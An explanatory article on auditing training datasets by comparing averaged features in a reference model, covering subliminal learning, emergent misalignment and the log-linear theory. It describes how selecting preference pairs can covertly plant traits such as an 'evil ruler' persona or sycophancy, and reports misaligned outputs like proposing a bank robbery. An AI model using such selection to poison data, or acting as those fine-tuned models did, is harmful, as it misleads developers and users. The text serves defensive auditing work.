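# Auditing Training Data by Comparing Average Features in a Reference Model

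## What does it mean to audit a dataset without reading its examples?

A training-data audit is a check that developers make on a dataset before they train a language model on it, to find out how the training will change the model's behaviour. Usually a person or another language model reads a sample of the examples. This works when the problem is in individual examples, such as a slur, a leaked password or a recipe for a poison. It works less well for a coordinated shift, which is a small tendency that many examples share but that is too weak to notice in any one of them. To detect such shifts, researchers have begun to try a statistical approach. They run the dataset through a language model, record numbers from inside the model or from its output, average them over all the examples, and compare the averages with those of a dataset they trust.

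### How examples change a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is about −4.6. The closer the log-probability is to zero, the more probable the response is under the model.

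Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. Developers first train the model on a large body of general text, then train it further in a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Demonstrations and preference data contain finished responses that an auditor can examine before training, but in this kind of reinforcement learning the model writes its answers as it trains, so only the prompts are available beforehand.

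A demonstration is a prompt $p_i$ with a response $r_i$ for the model to imitate. Fine-tuning looks for new weights, giving a new model $M'$, that make the responses in the dataset as probable as possible:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr\nolimits_{M'}[\,r_i \mid p_i\,]$$

Preference data comes in triples: a prompt, a response marked as chosen and a response marked as rejected. Training roughly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, without specifying which property of a response the developers cared about. A good answer to a coding question is correct, but it also has a tone, a length and a typical vocabulary, and learning anything that makes the answer more probable improves the training objective.

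The datasets are large. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its open model family, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 examples in one of the demonstration sets and 259,922 pairs in the matching preference set. At a minute per example, one person would need about eighteen working years to read the demonstrations alone. A patient reader or a fast model might still read them all, but two experiments from 2025 show why the audit could fail even then.

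### Owls and insecure code

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the first in a 2025 paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. They start with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. They give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which says that it loves owls. They then ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), gives the example of 693, 738, 556 continued with 347, 982. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format. The student trains on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When the researchers later ask for its favourite animal, the student has become much more likely to answer "owl". Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning.

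They also looked for the owl trait in the numbers. They gave the data to other language models as judges, and they put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait by reading alone. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that none of these attempts detected or identified the trait.

The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models with several animals. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size (its rank) the user chooses. With data from a wolf-loving teacher, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% at the rank where the effect was strongest. It was back near 10% at the largest rank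 they tried, and the transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt at testing differed from the one in training. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it by changing which parts of the student they trained. It is therefore unclear how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. For auditing, it is enough that a dataset can carry a tendency that people reading its examples do not find.

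The other experiment shows a different way that reading the examples can fall short. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. One model, trained only on wrong answers about cars, responded to a request for quick ways to make money by proposing a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect.

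Any competent programmer who read the insecure code would see the flaw in each example, but would probably not foresee the bank robbery. Examples that look worse are also not necessarily more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that inspecting such data at face value often does not settle whether broad misalignment will follow.

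Both experiments used data that researchers had built for the purpose, but the problem has also occurred in a commercial product. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered after the model's release. Reading the examples can help predict such side effects. In the paper's own test, machine-learning researchers predicted them correctly in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, where guessing gives 50%. Both still made mistakes, so another kind of evidence could help.

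### What the audit measures

When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These are intermediate results that the model uses to compute its next prediction. They reflect recognisable properties of the text, such as its subject or tone, and many that a reader would not recognise. An auditor can record activations or other features, where "feature" broadly means any number or vector that a model produces for an example.

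The log-probability of the response is a feature, and so is the change in that log-probability when the auditor adds a system prompt, such as one about loving owls. Another feature is a gradient, the direction in which the model's internal numbers would have to move to make the response more probable. This gives some indication of what training on that example would do. Raw activations are hard to interpret, so many researchers pass them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents them using a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. People can often describe a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o and found that one latent, which they labelled "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined.

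To get from single examples to a dataset, the auditor averages. If $f(p_i, r_i)$ is the feature's value for one example, its average over a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples is

$$\bar f(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(p_i, r_i)$$

This average is the feature expectation. Activations and latents have a value at each token, so we first average them over the tokens of each text, then across texts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-step average, as Wang and colleagues did earlier, to compare two models on the same 44 prompts. The difference in averages shows what training changed. An audit instead compares two datasets in the same model.

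The auditor runs two datasets through a reference model whose weights stay fixed. One is the candidate, which someone proposes to train on, and the other is a control, ideally made of answers to the same prompts from a source known to be clean. For each feature, the auditor computes the difference in averages, $\bar f(\text{candidate}) - \bar f(\text{control})$, and tests whether it is larger than ordinary variation between examples would produce by chance. Once the averages have narrowed down where to look, the auditor may read the examples in which the standout features are strongest, push the model's activations along a suspicious feature's direction to see how the model's answers change, or fine-tune a small model as a trial.

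This is not yet a standard procedure, and its justification is partly inferred from theory. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the paper behind the lecture notes of the same name, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) argue that log-probabilities have an approximately linear structure in which the small effects of individual examples add up. They used this idea to train behaviours into a model by selecting examples from an ordinary dataset that favoured those behaviours. An audit applies the same reasoning in reverse, and Syla and Li conclude that auditing must consider aggregate effects as well as individual examples.

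The experimental support comes from several related methods, some closer to the strategy than others. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Before any training, it runs statistical tests on latents to find the concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses, so the rejected responses serve as a built-in control. Hadley and Gultepe compared average activations on a biased teacher's numbers with those on numbers from the same model without the bias. They also averaged gradients over the teacher's numbers alone and checked whether the result pointed along the direction in activation space they had used to bias the teacher. These projects use different features on different kinds of data, so success in one is weak evidence about the others.

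### Noticing, naming and finding

Whether an audit has succeeded depends on what the auditor wanted from it, and published methods aim at three different things.

The least demanding kind of audit detects that the candidate dataset differs from the control in a way that training might pick up. This takes only a measurement and a threshold for raising an alarm. Even an unexplained alarm is useful, because a developer can hold the dataset back. But two datasets with no hidden tendency will still differ on a great many features out of two million, because one has longer answers or more questions about cooking. An alarm is therefore evidence of a hidden tendency only to the extent that the control matches the candidate in everything else.

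Naming the behaviour that the data will teach is harder, because in practice the auditor does not know what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that someone who already knew the trait could simply test the trained model for it. Their method fine-tunes a model on several datasets from one teacher and looks for a change in the weights that recurs in all of them. They caution that it always returns some direction, whether or not a trait lies behind it, and that a person must then exaggerate that direction in the model and see how its behaviour changes. Hadley and Gultepe knew in advance which animal directions to check, and they acknowledge that they would probably not have recognised the signals they found without that knowledge.

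Hu and colleagues address the naming problem directly with a method called SALVE. It first uses optimisation to find a soft prompt, a string of input vectors that need not correspond to any words, which makes the responses in the dataset as probable as possible. It then asks the same model to put that prompt into words, and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. On number sequences from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a description that named the right animal. A rival method, in which GPT-5.4-mini saw examples from the dataset and proposed prompts that might explain them, named it in none of 20. The number sequences therefore contain information that identifies the animal, which a model can recover by optimisation but GPT-5.4-mini could not recover from the text.

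An auditor may instead want to find the examples responsible for a behaviour, to delete or rewrite them. This goal is partly ill-posed for a coordinated shift. If ten thousand examples each contribute a little, the auditor can at most rank them and choose a cutoff. Ranking also tends to require naming the behaviour first. Aden-Ali and colleagues, for example, score each example by how well it agrees with a behaviour that the user has already written as a system prompt.

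Even a sensible ranking can mislead about causes. Vetter and colleagues identified latents that drive emergent misalignment, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated those latents. Fine-tuning on the top documents did not reliably make models misaligned, even though they were full of villains, domination and harmful schemes and seemed a plausible origin for a malicious persona. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, so some of the effect must come from the form of the examples or their machine-written phrasing, neither of which the ranking was designed to detect.

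## Why should averages reveal what single examples do not?

Averaging over thousands of responses cancels most of the ordinary variation between them and leaves any coordinated shift, so an auditor can measure it. A measurable shift may still not matter, since two datasets can differ in ways that have no effect on a model trained on them. The argument that it does matter depends on an approximation called the log-linear view. If the approximation holds, the effect of training also depends on averages, so the auditor is measuring roughly the quantity that will change the model.

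### The log-linear view

Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a prompt and $r$ a response. The log-linear view supposes that one vector, $\phi(s)$, can represent the instructions and another, $\psi(p,r)$, can represent the prompt together with the response, so that the log-probability is approximately their inner product:

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[\,r \mid p, s\,] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

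An inner product is the sum of the products of entries in matching positions. If $\phi(s)$ were $(2,-1)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ were $(-1,3)$, the log-probability would be −5. Realistic vectors would be much longer, and Syla and Li suggest about 10,000 entries. The vectors only have to exist for the argument to hold, so an auditor never has to compute them.

The formula is restrictive because instructions cannot affect each response independently. Suppose a table has a row for each possible system prompt, a column for each pair of prompt and response, and the log-probability in each cell. If the vectors have $d$ entries, every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ basic rows, which means that the table, viewed as a matrix, has rank at most $d$. The converse also holds, so the log-linear view is equivalent to the claim that the table has approximately low rank. A table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns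 has 100 million cells, but if its rank is 100, two million numbers determine all of them.

### How well real models fit it

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested this on open models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. The full table is too large to compute, so they sampled parts of it. They took random passages from text such as Wikipedia articles, using up to 10,000 as beginnings and the same number as continuations. They joined each beginning to each continuation and recorded how probable a model found various next tokens. They then computed the table's singular values, which measure how much each further dimension adds to an approximation of the table. The $i$-th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ depending on the model.

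The important threshold for $\alpha$ is 1/2. The squared error of the best rank-$r$ approximation is the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the $r$-th. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, this sum stays bounded as the table grows, so a fixed rank gives a fixed accuracy. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. Golowich and colleagues measured about 0.54 for OLMo-7b and values slightly above 1/2 for most of the other models. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.37 before any training, so models seem to acquire the structure from training. The exponent also hardly changed between smaller and larger tables, which is the main reason to expect it to hold for tables too large to compute.

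However, an exponent of 0.54 is only just above the threshold. If the power law continued exactly and without end, it would take about 9,000 dimensions to account for half of the table's total squared size, and tens of trillions to account for nine tenths. The log-linear view is therefore a rough approximation, and its usefulness depends on whether the behaviours that matter lie among the dominant dimensions. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, also points out that a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, need not have low rank in the worst case.

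Two further experiments suggest that the dominant dimensions capture something real. In the first, Golowich and colleagues identified beginnings that were approximately weighted sums of other beginnings. These relationships largely survived when the researchers replaced the continuations with scrambled, meaningless text, and they were similar in different models. In the second, the researchers used the relationships to generate text. They expressed a new beginning as a weighted sum of others, ran the model only on those others, and sampled each next token from the weighted sum of its outputs. The result was closer to what the model would have written after the new beginning than an earlier version of the same model's output was, even when the other beginnings were scrambled. If a model's responses to nonsense contain information about its responses to ordinary text, it is less surprising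 that lists of numbers can carry a preference for owls.

These experiments used passages of text, but the theory of hidden behaviours is about system prompts and responses. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture on the work with Aden-Ali and others, Shetty (2026) reports that a similar check on sampled system prompts, prompts and responses also found approximately low-rank structure.

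### What training does with an average

Developers usually fine-tune without a special system prompt, so the relevant vector is $\phi(\varnothing)$, which represents the model's default behaviour. Syla and Li state a working hypothesis about fine-tuning: the vectors $\psi(p,r)$ hardly move, and most of the change is in $\phi(\varnothing)$. Write $\phi$ for this movable vector. Since the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to one, the model is

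$$\Pr\nolimits_\phi[\,r\mid p\,] = \frac{\exp\langle \phi,\psi(p,r)\rangle}{Z_p(\phi)}, \qquad Z_p(\phi)=\sum_{r'}\exp\langle\phi,\psi(p,r')\rangle$$

Fine-tuning maximises the mean log-probability of the responses in the dataset. To see which way it pushes $\phi$, take the gradient. The numerator contributes $\psi(p_i,r_i)$ for each example. The derivative of $\log Z_p$ is the average of $\psi$ over all possible responses, weighted by how probable the model currently finds them. Altogether,

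$$\nabla_\phi\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Pr\nolimits_\phi[\,r_i\mid p_i\,] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(p_i,r_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\Pr_\phi[\cdot\mid p_i]}\big[\psi(p_i,r)\big]$$

The first term is the average of $\psi$ over the data, and the second is its average over the responses the model would give to the same prompts. Training moves the model in the direction of the difference between these averages and stops when they are equal.

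So if the assumptions hold exactly, the responses affect training only through their average $\psi$. Two datasets with the same prompts and the same average would produce the same model, even if they had no response in common. Each example that leans slightly towards owls adds a small amount to the sum, and no single example needs to be about owls.

The audit needs a comparison because of the second term. If the candidate's responses are in English and the model would have answered in English anyway, this property appears in both averages and cancels. A dataset of the model's own ordinary responses would, on average, not push the model in any direction. The published lecture notes simplify the objective to the inner product of $\phi$ with the sum of the data's $\psi$ vectors, omitting the normalising term $Z_p$. If this expression were taken literally, training could increase the objective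 without limit by making $\phi$ longer, and the dataset's raw average would matter rather than its difference from the model's average.

The identity also explains how training on one subject can affect another. The model uses the same $\phi$ for every prompt. After a small step along the gap, a response to an unrelated question becomes more probable if its $\psi$ lies further in that direction than the model's usual responses to that question do. Training on number sequences can therefore change the model's answer to a question about a favourite animal, even if the two share only a direction.

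The calculation is simpler for preference data because the chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt, so $Z_p$ cancels when we subtract one log-probability from the other. The usual training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities relative to its starting value. Its first step moves $\phi$ in the direction of the average of $\psi(p,r^+)-\psi(p,r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the chosen response and $r^-$ the rejected one. The rejected responses take the place of the model's own responses in the earlier formula.

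### A score for a suspected instruction

Since the auditor cannot observe $\psi$, the theory needs something measurable. Suppose the auditor suspects a particular behaviour and can describe it in a system prompt $s$, such as one about loving owls. The logit-linear score of a response is the amount by which that system prompt raises the reference model's log-probability of it:

$$\Delta_s(p,r)=\log\Pr\nolimits_M[\,r\mid p,s\,]-\log\Pr\nolimits_M[\,r\mid p\,]\;\approx\;\langle\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

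For a preference pair, the score is $\Delta_s(p,r^+)-\Delta_s(p,r^-)$. The auditor computes the score for a single response by running the model on it twice, with and without the system prompt, and doesn't need gradients or access to internal activations. Because the inner product is linear, the average score over a dataset is approximately the inner product of $\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$ with the average $\psi$. This measures how far the average $\psi$ lies along the direction in which the system prompt moves the model.

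It is tempting to treat zero as the neutral value, so that a positive average means the data favour owls. But on responses that the reference model writes without the system prompt, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\Pr_M[\cdot\mid p]}\big[\Delta_s(p,r)\big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\Pr\nolimits_M[\cdot\mid p]\,\big\|\,\Pr\nolimits_M[\cdot\mid p,s]\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so clean output from the reference model has a negative average score for any system prompt that changes the model's behaviour on these prompts. This is because, on average, no other distribution predicts a model's output as well as the one that produced it.

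By the same reasoning, the average score is positive, and again equal to a KL divergence, when a teacher has written the responses under the system prompt. Hu and colleagues prove this and base their SALVE method on it. On their number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the average loss (the negative log-probability) was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's real one, so the average score was about +0.11. Their proof assumes that the teacher sampled the responses from its full distribution and that nobody filtered them, and real datasets often satisfy neither condition.

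Responses by people or other models have their own baselines, which could be well below zero. An average of −0.02 might be a warning sign if clean answers to the same prompts average −0.05. Preference pairs partly avoid this problem. If both responses come from the same source and the label has nothing to do with owls, the baselines cancel and the expected score is zero. But if one model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones, the score will also reflect the difference between the two models.

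### One response and ten thousand

A small example shows how much averaging can help. Suppose a model's response can take one of two forms, such as a list that ends with an even number or one that ends with an odd number. The model normally produces each form half the time, but under a hidden system prompt it produces the even form 55% of the time.

Someone who sees a single response can do barely better than chance at telling which model produced it. If the normal model and the prompted one are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess "prompted" when the number is even and "normal" when it is odd. This guess is right with probability $\tfrac12(0.55)+\tfrac12(0.50)=0.525$. A more intelligent reader could not do better, because the response contains no further information about which model produced it.

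Now use the logit-linear score. An even ending scores $\log(0.55/0.50)\approx 0.095$, and an odd one scores $\log(0.45/0.50)\approx -0.105$. The average is −0.005 for the normal model and +0.005 for the prompted one. The difference, 0.010, is a tenth of the ordinary spread of the scores, whose standard deviation is about 0.10. But if we average over 10,000 responses from each source, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.0014. The difference is then about seven standard errors:

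$$z\approx\frac{0.0100}{0.0014}\approx 7$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a trillion comparisons. With 1,000 responses from each source, $z$ would be about 2.2, and with 100 it would be about 0.7, which is indistinguishable from noise. The value of $z$ grows with the square root of the number of responses, so a signal present in only part of the data takes many more examples to detect.

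A person with a spreadsheet could find the same shift by counting even last digits, but they would first have to know which of a response's many properties to count. The logit-linear score helps with this. The auditor names a behaviour, such as loving owls, and the reference model gives a positive weight to whatever features of the text go with it, so the auditor need not know that the relevant feature is the last digit. But averaging helps only if the chosen score or feature registers the difference. If the reference model's probabilities for these lists did not depend on the system prompt, every score would be zero, and averaging over more examples would not help.

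The example also assumes that the responses are independent. If the dataset contains each response ten times, it provides only a tenth as much evidence as its size suggests.

### Planting a behaviour by selection

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Aden-Ali and colleagues tested whether weak tendencies add up during training, using a method they call logit-linear selection. They started from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They wrote a system prompt for a target behaviour, scored every pair of responses with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, and kept the top tenth. According to the Stanford slides, the method also divides each score by the length of the responses, so that long answers do not dominate, and discards pairs with negative scores. The researchers then removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, trained a student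 model on the rest, and tested it without the system prompt.

Shetty describes three kinds of behaviour. In one experiment, the system prompt expressed love for a particular animal, and the researchers deleted every pair that mentioned it. They then asked the student ten general questions, 100 times each, and counted how many answers mentioned the animal. One student's explanation of household budgeting compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. In another experiment, the system prompt called for answers in a foreign language, such as Spanish. The researchers kept only English training examples, but the student still answered English questions in the foreign language. The last system prompt described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. When the researchers asked the resulting student how it would handle challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom,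 it recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives.

The effect also appeared when the student came from a different model family than the model used to select the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that different models have similar $\psi$ vectors. But subliminal learning from number sequences works best when teacher and student share a base model, so how similar the vectors are seems to depend on the data.

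Other researchers have reproduced the method. Hu and colleagues used a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, and selected 25,000 for sycophancy and 25,000 for misalignment. They trained five students on each selection, including the scoring model, a Llama model and a Qwen model. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the target trait compared with both the untrained student and a student trained on random pairs. The random pairs served as a control because preference training can change a model's tone whatever the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) selected pairs for a love of owls from four other preference datasets and also obtained the effect, though not under every training configuration.

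Selection works better on preference data than on demonstrations. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that demonstration datasets are less varied, with $\psi$ vectors that already point towards some other behaviour, which can outweigh the selected one. In preference data, subtracting the rejected response removes much of this shared direction and leaves more varied directions to choose from.

A theorem, which Shetty states informally, also supports the method. It applies when the log-linear approximation holds, training leaves the $\psi$ vectors fixed, and the scoring model is close to the student's starting point. Under these conditions, any model that nearly optimises the DPO objective on the selected pairs will have changed its preferences between responses in a way that correlates, by at least some constant, with the change the system prompt would have caused. The theorem therefore gives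 the direction of the change, but not how often the student will mention owls.

The experiments show that a dataset's average score can cause a behaviour that the examples do not mention, but they do not show that small shifts are dangerous. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average of the top tenth would be about 1.75 standard deviations above that of the full dataset. An auditor who tested the right system prompt would need only a handful of the selected pairs to notice the difference. In the example with even and odd endings, the shift was only 0.1 standard deviations, and the experiments did not test whether a shift that small would change a trained model's behaviour.

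### Where the argument can fail

The assumption that training leaves $\psi$ fixed is probably the weakest. A large model can raise the probability of a training response by memorising it, which changes how the model treats that response and need not move $\phi$. Feng and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with a LoRA add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. The data were identical, and therefore so were the averages, so the averages alone cannot explain the difference.

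With 500,000 sequences, however, the students acquired the preference strongly at every LoRA rank tested, and so did a student with all its weights trained. This revises the conclusion of Nief and colleagues that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. For larger add-ons, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences were less effective than two passes over 25,800 different ones. Feng and colleagues attribute this to memorisation becoming harder with every new example, while a general tendency fits new examples without further learning. The log-linear view suggests another, compatible reason, which is that more unique examples reduce the noise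 in the average and repeated examples do not. Both explanations imply that the argument from averages should work best for large, varied datasets, which are also the hardest to check by reading.

The calculation is also most reliable for small updates. The DPO setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. In the log-linear view, the first step has the same direction whatever the value of $\beta$. On one public dataset, Feng and colleagues found that a student barely acquired the owl preference at $\beta=0.02$ and acquired it more strongly when they raised $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16. One might have expected the opposite, because with a small $\beta$ training keeps pushing on all pairs almost equally as the model moves away, which should make the average matter even more. One possible explanation is that a model trained with a small $\beta$ moves so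 far from its starting point that the linear approximation no longer holds. Feng and colleagues suspect that holding the model back favours simple changes, and that a liking for owls is one.

Low rank may also be the wrong explanation even if models have it. The Stanford slides list this as an open question, and Feng and colleagues review several rival explanations. One is that the trait passes to the student through a few rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced something different. Averaging over all tokens would then dilute the signal, and an auditor would do better to give more weight to the tokens where the system prompt changes the model's prediction most. Another is that the student learns a single direction in activation space that imitates the teacher's system prompt, which would favour averaging activations rather than log-probabilities.

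Finally, a student may not pick up a tendency that is present in its training data. When Hu and colleagues ran their number experiment on four open models, the two from the Llama 3 family barely changed under standard training, yet SALVE still worked on their data. An audit of averages would probably flag such a dataset, and the developer might then train on it and see no effect. The warning would still be useful, because the Llama students acquired the preference when the researchers trained only their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

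## How is such an audit run, and what does it cost?

Most of an audit is simple arithmetic that a single graphics processor can handle. Choosing the control and setting the alarm threshold are harder, because any two datasets differ in topic, length and style, and a large enough audit will detect all of these differences.

### Choosing a control

Another public dataset of the same kind is the easiest control to obtain, but usually a poor one. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell whether a passage came from C4 or FineWeb, two collections of web text drawn from the Common Crawl archive and passed through similar filters. The model was right 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied samples were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for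 guessing. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, a model trained on the resulting text was still right 72% of the time. If a single passage is often enough to identify its collection, averages over thousands of passages will differ on many features, and these differences are not evidence of a hidden behaviour.

An earlier version of the candidate dataset is a better control. Suppose a developer has trained on a dataset without trouble and now wants to add 50,000 examples. Comparing the new examples with the old ones shows what the addition would change. Any tendency they share cancels out, so the comparison can't show that the old data is free of problems. A difference may also mean only that the new examples cover new topics.

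The auditor can remove differences in topic by using the same prompts for both datasets. The control answers could come from an earlier version of the model that wrote the candidate, but every model leaves its own traces in its text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, had six public models continue the same openings of web pages, and a classifier identified which model wrote each text 85% of the time (chance was 17%). They then trained three models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. A classifier still identified the source 46% of the time (chance was 33%). Two versions of a commercial model probably differ in far more than the seed.

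The log-linear view is a reason to use the reference model's own answers as a control. If the reference model resembles the model the developer will train, the difference in averages directly estimates the direction in which training will push. But the difference also includes the ordinary style of whoever wrote the candidate data. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models' answers to the same 1,000 chat prompts and found that Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than nine other models. Training on Grok-4's answers would presumably teach that habit, so the audit would be right to report it, but such a large difference could distract auditors from a smaller, more worrying one.

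The best control is a dataset with the same prompts and the same source but without the suspected cause. Researchers who plant a trait can easily make one. Egan and colleagues, for example, also generated data from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. An auditor who receives a finished dataset can make one only if the supplier reveals which model and instructions produced the data.

The rejected responses in preference data control for different things depending on how the pairs were generated. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and the responses in a pair differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed mostly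 in content.

When no matched control exists, the auditor can adjust for known differences. Movva and colleagues test each feature in a regression that also includes the difference in word count between the two responses, so a feature that just tends to appear in long answers gets little credit. This corrects only for properties the auditor thinks to include.

### From tokens to averages

The auditor then runs both datasets through the reference model with the same chat format and length limit. One reference model is enough, even if several other models wrote the texts. When both datasets use the same prompts, it makes sense to record features only over the responses, since the prompts contribute nothing to the difference.

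The auditor usually averages a feature's values over the tokens of a response, but this dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. The maximum preserves such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. A third option is the value at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares all three on texts about companies' environmental, social and governance records. The last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two. For sparse autoencoder latents, which are zero on most tokens, Bhalla and colleagues record both the maximum and the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active.

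Text length distorts most of these choices. If a latent activates at random on one token in a thousand, it will activate at least once in 18% of 200-token answers and 33% of 400-token answers, so under max pooling a dataset of longer answers appears to contain more of every feature. Mean pooling instead understates localized differences in longer texts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts whose activations differ only at the last token. The mean-pooled difference is then the last-token difference divided by the text's length, so the same signal looks ten times weaker in a text ten times as long.

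Raw activations can also mislead an auditor because many models produce enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance of a layer's activations along a single direction. The distance between two average activations would then mostly reflect differences along that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and averaging over response tokens leaves that position out automatically. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first position, so the auditor would have to subtract that direction from the activations or divide each feature by its standard deviation.

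An auditor can compute each feature's mean and variance with little memory by keeping only a running count, sum and sum of squares. Storing every token's activations from one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, would take about 8 terabytes for a billion tokens. Storing one pooled vector per response is a reasonable compromise. At 500 tokens per response, this takes about 16 gigabytes for the same billion tokens, and the auditor can later regroup the examples without running the model again.

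### Testing the difference

The Welch test compares the averages of one feature. It divides their difference by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{\bar f(\text{candidate})-\bar f(\text{control})}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of the feature in the candidate and the control, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of examples. The test allows the two variances to differ, which is useful because a control from one model often varies less than a candidate from many sources. If both datasets contain answers to the same prompts, the auditor should subtract the control's value from the candidate's for each prompt and then test whether the average difference is zero. This removes the variation that comes from the prompts. If the feature's values for the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, for instance, it halves the number of examples needed.

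The Welch test misses changes that leave a feature's average unchanged. A dataset whose responses flatter half the users and insult the other half could have an ordinary average on a latent for warmth. The test also misses small shifts spread over many features. With 10,000 examples in each dataset, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations gives an expected $z$ of only 1.4, too small to stand out in any one feature. But if 1,000 independent features shift this much, the sum of their squared $z$-values is about 3,000, while chance alone would give 1,000 with a standard deviation of 45.

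A joint test of many averages uses this accumulated evidence. The classical version, Hotelling's $T^2$, also takes the correlations between features into account:

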